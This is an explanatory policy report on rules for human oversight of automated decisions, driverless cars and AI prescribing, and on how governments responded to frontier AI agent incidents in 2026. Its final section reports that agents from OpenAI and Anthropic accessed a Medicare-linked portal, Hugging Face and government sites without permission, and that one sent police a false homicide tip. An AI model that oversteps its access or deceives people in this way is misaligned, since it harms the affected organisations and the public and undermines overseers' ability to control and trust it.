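Once Article 14 applies, an inspector would check whether the system's design let the clerk understand the score, reject it and stop the system, regardless of whether the decision was automated. A bank could satisfy much of this with good software and training while giving the clerk six seconds per file. The AI Act separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An impossible workload could breach that duty, but neither provision sets a minimum time for a decision.

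### Firing in California and arrests by Homeland Security

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, so similar protections depend on states and individual agencies. California enacted one such protection in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee.

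The law also covers employers who rely "primarily" on software. They must have a human corroborate the decision, using the data behind the software's output or other evidence such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the human cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data the software used.

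This is stricter than either European rule in that the software's output cannot support a dismissal until someone has found other grounds to trust it or has checked the underlying data. Once the state shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

However, the law is narrow. Unlike a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, it does not cover hiring. According to HR Dive, Newsom objected that the earlier bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses that used harmless tools. The California State Assembly described the new bill as a narrower version of the vetoed one. During the 2026 session, legislators also dropped references to "deactivation", the usual word for removing a driver from a platform such as Uber, and replaced "worker" with "employee". A driver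 like those in the Amsterdam case could therefore lack protection in California if he were legally an independent contractor.

Enforcement is limited too. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue, leaving the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can award further remedies. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote the bill, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to the California State Senate. The law gives humans control of the final decision to fire someone, but software can still monitor employees, rank them and recommend whom to dismiss.

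In January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security issued Directive 139-08, which prohibited its staff from relying on AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement actions, civil enforcement actions or denials of government benefits, as FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported. The department revised the directive in September 2026. The revision kept this ban, including for arrests and searches, but let the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a prohibition.

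MeriTalk reports that the officer must consult the relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver, and that a waiver cannot override the law or government-wide policy. The department therefore could not use one to avoid a court's standards for an arrest. But where only the directive prohibits a use, one of the department's own officials can now lift the prohibition. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a similar waiver, but the Pentagon must tell Congress when it grants one.

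The revision also changed when the department requires human oversight. The earlier version required it for AI that affected safety or rights or was used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. A program that supplies one minor input to a final decision may no longer need human oversight.

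The waiver power does not show that the department plans to arrest people based only on a computer's output. Outsiders also have difficulty finding out which systems the department uses. In July 2026, FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that the department had published its list of AI uses months late and had backtracked on the deployment status of some systems.

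### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

These rules assume that a human reviewer improves the decision. Ben Green, a researcher who studies government algorithms, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. He also thought that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human review helps agencies justify using faulty algorithms and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. In his view, an agency should have to present evidence that its oversight works, and win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

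Later experiments give him considerable support. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of hiring and lending in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). It recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI system that discriminated and others recommendations from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. This study is the most relevant to the bank clerk because it tested people from her industry on a similar task.

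*No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI advice. People who had no AI advice, or whose advice favoured no race, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, people favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. Participants were not filling a real job, but they had the candidates' résumés and could have ignored the advice.

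Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of its suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct answer.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
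| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The sample was small, but the drop in accuracy was very large.

How an organization arranges reviewers' work also affects whether they catch an AI's mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to correct each mistake they flagged, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. A bank would probably wrongly refuse more loans if its clerks had to write a report to overturn an AI's refusal but could confirm one with a click.

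In their legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) mainly object that the Act asks providers to make awareness of automation bias possible but does not adequately address design and context as its causes. They also think the duty will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning appears on a clerk's screen, but the warning does not give the clerk more time or make it easier to disagree with the system.

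Some evidence favours human reviewers. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose software had shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They were trained, were making real decisions and had information from the callers, which may explain why they did better than people in experiments who had little beyond the file and the machine's advice.

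Judges have also kept some independence from software. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used a randomized trial in Wisconsin in which judges received an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases but not others. The assessments did not significantly improve the judges' decisions on cash bail. But the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, so removing the human would have been a mistake in that court.

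People also defer to human advisers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Replacing the software with a human adviser would therefore not necessarily make the clerk more critical.

Together, the studies contradict the idea that human review is a reliable safeguard, but they do not show that it is useless. Reviewers seem most likely to help when they have information the software lacks and when disagreeing with its output is a normal part of their job.

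### Someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. *Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, 2023) lists several others, including justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected and making someone accountable. A rejected borrower may want to explain that she missed a payment because she was in hospital, and to hear a reason from a person, even a disappointing one. A court can also question a loan officer about why he refused someone, which it cannot do with an automated score.

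This reply is right that accuracy is not all that matters, but it does not justify the clerk's role in the example. She did not hear from the borrower, and if a court asked why she refused the loan, she could only repeat the score. Blaming her would also be unfair, because the bank decided how much time and information she had. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

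The bank is the better party to hold responsible because it chose the software, set the pass mark and can compensate the borrower. The law can do this without requiring a human to approve each refusal, just as it can hold a commander liable for a weapon after launch. The SCHUFA ruling takes this approach by placing legal duties on the company that calculates the score. A borrower who wants to be heard needs a person with authority to listen to her, but that can happen after the refusal.

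### When oversight limits the software

A duty of oversight limits software's autonomy if the software's recommendations have no effect until a person finds good reason to accept them. California's law comes closest to this, because it requires an employer that relies primarily on software to discard any output that its reviewer cannot corroborate. But this requirement could become weak in practice if a manager can corroborate a productivity score by looking at the same productivity data, because that checks the arithmetic without assessing whether the employee deserves to lose his job.

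A ban on "sole" reliance is easier to satisfy. An official who glances at a file before denying a benefit could claim that the software was not the only basis for the denial, unless a court or auditor requires evidence that the glance could have changed the outcome. Without such evidence, the decision is almost as automated as before, even though an official has signed it.

Real oversight is also expensive. Suppose a large lender's software recommends 3,000 refusals a day. One clerk spending six seconds on each could review them all in five hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 500 hours, and the lender would need 63 clerks working eight-hour days. A duty to review every refusal properly would remove much of the saving that made the software attractive, so companies have a strong reason to prefer the six-second review. To find out how long a lender spends on each review, a regulator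 could start by checking how many reviewers it employs.

For large numbers of routine decisions, a right of appeal may be a better use of reviewers' time. If 5% of the 3,000 applicants object and each objection takes ten minutes, the reviews take 25 hours a day, about three clerks' work. The software would still act first, but its decision would not be final. This saves money partly because some people do not know that they can object, and a lender can make that group larger by using token reviewers. If the clerk's click is enough to take the refusal outside Article 22, the lender no longer has to tell applicants under that article's rules that software decided, or offer them reconsideration by a human.

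## Driverless cars and AI prescribing: autonomy under licence

Governments that allow driverless cars decide beforehand where the cars may drive and who will pay if they crash, because a crash cannot be reversed afterwards, as a loan refusal made by software can be if the borrower contests it successfully. They also keep the power to take the cars off the road. Under these terms, Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides hundreds of thousands of taxi rides a week without human drivers. Utah has taken a similar approach to medicine, letting an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

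### California's three stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies work up to driverless service in three stages. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then can apply for "deployment", which means offering them to the public. Revised rules announced in April require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company that wants to charge for rides also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which granted a request from Waymo in August.

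Few companies reach the last stage of California's permit process for driverless cars. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have received a permit to test without a driver, and three have received a permit to deploy cars with no driver. One of those three, Cruise, has since lost its deployment permit.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to define the conditions in which its cars can drive themselves, such as road types, weather and hours, and to certify that it has designed the cars so that they cannot drive themselves in any others. The company must submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. It must also show that it could pay for injuries and damage through insurance, a bond or its own funds. It must apply again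 to enter a new area, add a type of road or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour.

These rules give the car operational autonomy but not goal autonomy. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the driving task as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, and excludes choosing destinations from it. The passenger enters an address, and the car works out how to change lanes to get there.

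Officials can also give orders to a fleet. Since July 2026, companies deploying driverless cars have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and have staff who can immobilize or move a car as the officials direct. If officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, since there is no driver to ticket. The deployment rules set no fine for this notice, but it can lead the DMV to demand information about the incident.

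California's rules for autonomous vehicles are unusually strict. According to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, at least 26 other states have welcomed tests under less prescriptive rules.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

California law distinguishes a remote driver, who brakes or steers a car in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives it information, advice or revised goals while it drives itself. Waymo's remote staff are assistants, who "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to a company statement in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

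In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that safety practices varied significantly and that the companies were not open about them. Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 10 miles an hour, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla*. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told the senator's office that its system follows a remote specialist's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

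In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per assistant per hour. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, each assistant would have had about 17 moving cars to look after. That is far too many to watch closely, so the system depends on most trips needing no help. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and the ratio may have changed.

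When a child runs into the road, a driverless car has to brake before a remote assistant could learn of the danger. Humans do not make decisions like this, which matter most for safety. Remote assistants can help with slower problems, such as an unusual road closure, but this works best when the software detects that it needs help. Software that fails to recognize a construction zone is unlikely to request help driving through it.

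### Comparing crash rates

Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company funds and carries out this research itself. It compares its cars with an estimate of how often people crash in the same cities. The estimate is based mainly on police reports and adjusted for unreported injury crashes.

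This design is better than a comparison with the national average, because city driving differs from driving on empty country roads. But it isn't a randomized experiment, and Waymo's researchers chose how to estimate the human crash rate. Outsiders can check some of the company's figures, since it must report crashes to the federal government. The Los Angeles Times analysed the federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars.

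The choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 82%. Waymo's cars are probably safer than the average driver on city streets, where they have driven most of their miles. The figure is much weaker evidence about freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers only in November 2025.

The required test is also too short to prove that a car is safe. If human drivers in a city have, as a round figure, four injury crashes per million miles, they would average 0.2 over the test's 50,000 miles. A machine five times as dangerous would average one, but would still have a 37% chance of finishing the test without an injury crash (e⁻¹, if crashes happen independently). A week of commercial service provides more evidence about injuries than the whole test. At four million miles a week, human drivers would have 16 injury crashes, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about three.

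Deaths take longer to measure. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have two or three deaths over the distance Waymo covers in a year. A regulator that insisted on statistical proof before deployment would never get it. California instead asks for a good argument in advance that the cars are safe, then allows them on the road and monitors them, so its power to withdraw permits is essential to safety.

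### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023) reports that the DMV cited the cars' performance and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the suspension order, Cruise at first showed investigators only the beginning of the video, leaving out the dragging. Cruise denied withholding anything.

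At first Cruise planned to continue in other cities, but within days it stopped driverless service everywhere. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the next month.

The fine was trivial for a company the size of General Motors, but Cruise could not run its main business without the permits it lost. The case also exposed a weakness in this kind of licensing. The regulator relied on a video that Cruise held, and a company that fears losing its permit has a reason to hide its worst failures. California's current rules partly address this by letting the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

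### Waymo's ban from the freeways

Waymo's permit was expanded and later narrowed. In November 2025 the California DMV let the company operate well beyond its existing areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways the same month.

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix and seven times around San Francisco in April and May 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it and that he expected to die. According to the recall notice, the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway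 rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

Any changes Waymo made did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The order covers both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

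The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", which under its rules means that a severe injury is substantially likely unless the DMV acts before it can finish investigating. It acted even though, according to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The revised rules allow the DMV to restrict a permit by road type, area, hours or fleet size, so it did not need to shut down the whole service, and Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

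The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The same report describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after a software update that should have prevented it.

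These repeated failures show how hard it is to tell whether a company has fixed a driving system. They also show that California will restrict the leading American company when its cars fail, even though they appear safer than human drivers overall. The restriction caused the state little disruption, however, because Californians can still drive themselves to work. A ban would be harder to impose if driverless cars had replaced most human drivers.

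### Who answers for the driving in Britain

Punishing a passenger makes little sense when a driverless car runs a red light, so Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves most of the responsibility to companies. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for the way it drives.

The Act covers two modes of self-driving. In one, a "user-in-charge" sits where they could take control but does not drive. A commuter might read her email on the motorway while the car drives itself. If the car speeds, she generally commits no offence. She loses this protection if the car signals her to take over and she fails to do so in time. She also remains responsible for matters such as insuring the car. In the other mode, nobody in the vehicle has to be able to drive it, and a licensed operator oversees the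 journey.

Insurers pay people injured by an automated car. If a company breaks its regulatory requirements, the government can also order it to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". These rules avoid the problem of the bank clerk who takes the blame for a score she could not judge.

An authorisation under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* must name the features that make the vehicle self-driving. It must also specify the places and circumstances in which they work, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The safety principles under the Act aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison with the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Taylor Wessing notes that the government may withdraw,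 change or suspend an authorisation if the vehicle commits any traffic infraction.

Most of this is untested. Carrilho wrote in September 2026 that the British government was aiming for full implementation in 2027, so it has not yet disciplined a company as California has.

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its law requires each one to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Nobody has to approve its ordinary driving.

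### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system made by the startup Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first state-approved one in the United States that lets AI legally take part in decisions about renewals.

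Laws on medical practice would normally prevent AI prescribing. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which suspends certain requirements for a limited time if the company meets conditions. The published agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lasts 12 months, and the state's professional licensing division is a party to it. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*) that the lines between who does what in medicine are "kind of sacred", but that his department draws and redraws such lines all the time.

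The system evaluates a patient's answers and can renew an existing prescription without a clinician being involved at that moment, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. It cannot start a patient on a new drug. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* reports that renewals last 30 to 90 days, that the pilot excludes controlled substances, and that the system passes a case to a clinician when it detects a medical concern.

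At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could handle that class alone. This resembles California's progression from cars with a safety driver to cars without one, and has the same statistical weakness. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 500 renewals, it would have about a 61% chance of getting through 250 without one (0.998²⁵⁰).

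Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance for the AI. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that Utah's agreements can include compensation for users, civil fines, and "cure periods", which give a company time to correct a breach before the state penalizes it. Cure periods are less suitable for dangerous prescriptions than for paperwork errors.

The evidence that the system works comes largely from its maker. According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic says its AI matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The remaining 1% could be harmless differences of opinion or drugs that would damage a patient's kidneys, so the number of patients harmed, or of renewals a doctor later reversed, would be more informative.

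On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require Doctronic to have access to the health records kept by a patient's regular doctor. Those records matter because a patient may forget to mention a diagnosis that makes a drug unsafe. The memorandum also covered how much information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair comparison, since a hurried doctor may not read the full record either.

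The AI Institute for Gastroenterology says the pilot began in October 2025, three months before the announcement. If so, the original 12 months are already over. Utah's decision on whether to extend the arrangement, and the evidence it uses to decide, will show more about its standards than the launch did.

### The therapy ban in Illinois

In August 2025, Illinois, by contrast, banned AI from making therapeutic decisions by itself or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

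Prescription renewal and therapy differ in ways that could justify different rules. A renewal means approving or refusing a drug and dose that a doctor has already chosen, while a therapy session can turn to any subject. A bad session may have no visible result until the client stops asking for help. People in crisis are less likely to notice that a machine's advice is wrong than a patient refilling a blood pressure drug.

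But the nature of the task can explain only part of the difference between Utah and Illinois. Before the Doctronic pilot, Utah had made a similar agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. The two states therefore disagree about how to handle new uses of AI in mental health, as well as about which uses are risky. Illinois requires a professional's approval as a general rule, while Utah is willing to grant exceptions and see how they turn out.

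### What makes a licence acceptable

Driverless taxis and prescription renewals have four features that make a licence workable. A general-purpose agent, which can do almost any computer task a user asks for, lacks most of them.

| Condition | Driverless taxi | Prescription renewal | General-purpose agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded task | Drive to a chosen address on permitted roads | Renew a listed drug for someone who already takes it | Almost anything a user requests |
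| Measurable safety | Crashes per million miles | Errors and harm per thousand renewals, though harm may appear late | No common unit |
| Insurance | Companies must show they can pay | A malpractice policy | Feasible where losses have a cap |
| A company the state can punish | The permit holder | The company in the agreement | Sometimes unclear or out of reach |

A bounded task lets a regulator know what it is permitting. But listing roads is not enough, because a boundary works only if the machine can detect that it has crossed it. Waymo's freeway incidents show this. The cars were on roads where they had permission to drive, but construction crews had changed those roads.

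Harm is easier to measure for driverless cars than for AI prescribing because a crash is obvious, immediate and officially recorded. Someone who gets the wrong pill may fall ill months later, and the illness may look like the disease the pill was supposed to treat. Utah can reduce this problem by limiting the pilot to drugs whose side effects doctors know well.

Insurance makes sure that victims get paid, and it gives the company a reason to be careful, since an insurer will charge more for a system that causes many claims. But software creates an unusual risk for insurers, because a fault in Waymo's software may affect the whole fleet, while a human driver's bad habits make only one car dangerous. Shared software also makes repairs easier, since one good update can fix thousands of cars.

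The threat of punishment matters most when a company needs the licence to make money, as Cruise did. A company that earned most of its income elsewhere could more easily give up the licence.

### Whether a general-purpose agent could get one

Suppose a bakery gives an AI agent access to its email, bank account and contracts. In one week the agent negotiates a lower price for flour, files a tax return and answers a customer who says a cake made her ill. The DMV lists the conditions in which a driverless car may operate, but a regulator doing the same for this agent would have to list most of what happens in a small business. There is also no equivalent of 50,000 test miles, because a thousand correct tax returns would not show how the agent handles a complaint about illness.

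The state could license particular uses of an agent rather than the agent itself. It could allow the bakery's agent to pay invoices of up to $500 from approved suppliers, with at most 200 payments a month. The regulator could count wrong payments, and an insurer would know that the bakery could lose at most $100,000 a month. Utah's pilot already works this way, since Doctronic's permission covers only prescription renewals.

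Licensing AI by activity has two serious limits. It works best for activities that already require a licence, such as driving, medicine and banking. Nobody needs a permit to write emails or negotiate the price of flour, and a state that required one for agents would have to inspect millions of ordinary tasks. Separate permits also don't address harm from combining permitted acts, such as when an agent reads a fraudster's email and pays the fake invoice attached.

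Finding a company to punish could be difficult too. If the bakery's agent harms someone, the fault may lie with the developer of the model, the firm that turned the model into an agent, or the baker who gave it careless instructions. A law could settle this the way Britain does for driverless vehicles, by refusing authorisation until a named company takes responsibility. That rule would be harder to enforce for software, because anyone can run it on a computer in another country, whereas a driverless taxi has a number plate and must be in California to break Californian traffic law.

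A state could still require that someone be able to stop any agent it licenses. The DMV's order taking Waymo off the freeways worked because Waymo could make its cars comply. An AI with no principal could not hold such a licence, however safely it drove, because nobody could carry out an order to suspend it.

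## How governments have responded to frontier AI agents

No government requires a licence like Waymo's for general-purpose agents, even those built on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into other organisations' computers without permission. Governments responded with inquiries, subpoenas and agreements. By early December, none appeared to have limited how long or how freely such an agent may act without a person's approval.

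### The incidents of 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data got into a portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the government in September through a public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In July, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and that one sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip.

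The Medicare agent exceeded its authority while working on a task people had given it, so the incident is not evidence of an AI choosing its own goals. OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time, but this ability was of little use while the company did not know what the agent had done.

### How the responses compare

The table sorts the main responses and the laws that already existed. Only the Illinois law directly limits what an AI may decide by itself, and it applies only to therapy.

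| Measure | Legal force in early December 2026 | Main aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia's planned safety standards | Not yet law | Reporting, outside testing and security |
| US Federal Trade Commission investigation | Binding demands for information | Consumer protection |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and audits |
| US-China incident channel | Political agreement | Communication between governments |
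| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding | Large-scale risks, including loss of control |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Disclosure of catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure of catastrophic risks |
| Illinois's therapy law | Binding | Autonomy, but only in therapy |

### Australia's promised regulator

An Australian parliamentary committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them.

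On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could penalize companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly.

Australia's proposed AI rules are not yet law. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia "will make it mandatory" to report models that go rogue. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review behind the announcement only asks officials to consider such a rule and sets no start date. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report do not change the law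 either. The government is expected to legislate in 2027, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The boldest idea under consideration is a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. Such a law would make it easier to prosecute a company when none of its staff intended the harm. HeadTopics reports that the Medicare agent broke no current law, although the federal police's stated reason for not investigating was only that nobody had formally reported a crime.

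Like other liability rules, the offence would not forbid autonomy. But courts might eventually decide that reasonable precautions include having someone watch the agent, which would limit its autonomy indirectly.

The committee also tried to give companies less reason to hide their failures, a problem in the Cruise case. It recommended barring regulators from using a company's mandatory incident reports to penalize it, though they could still investigate independently. Evaluators inside the company would have "employee-like access", so the government would not depend entirely on what the company chose to report.

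### Subpoenas and a voluntary accord in Washington

In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents and the risks of increasingly autonomous systems. This is the firmest response to the incidents because the companies must answer.

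The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading claims about how safe a product is, but it has no general power to decide how much autonomy an agent should have. A company that told its customers exactly what its agents might do would have a good defence against a charge of deception, though perhaps not of unfairness. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and those agents hack someone. He has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

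On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and set up an independent board committee to review the audits. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

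CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. The board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism and does not cover companies that have not signed it.

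The accord directly addresses the incidents, because the controls are supposed to ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways". It does not require a person to supervise an agent, so a company could let thousands of agents work alone and still keep its promise, as long as they stayed out of other people's computers.

The American public seems to want more than this. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The question does not distinguish between approving an agent's actions and being able to switch it off, so the poll is poor evidence of which limits people would accept.

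The next sign of a change may be a report from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days, or until about the start of February, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

### A hotline without a definition

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it could help because it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that an intrusion into sensitive Chinese infrastructure by an American company's agents was not a deliberate attack. The channel might keep such an intrusion from becoming a crisis, but it would not prevent the intrusion. It was also unclear what would count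 as an incident or who would answer the call.

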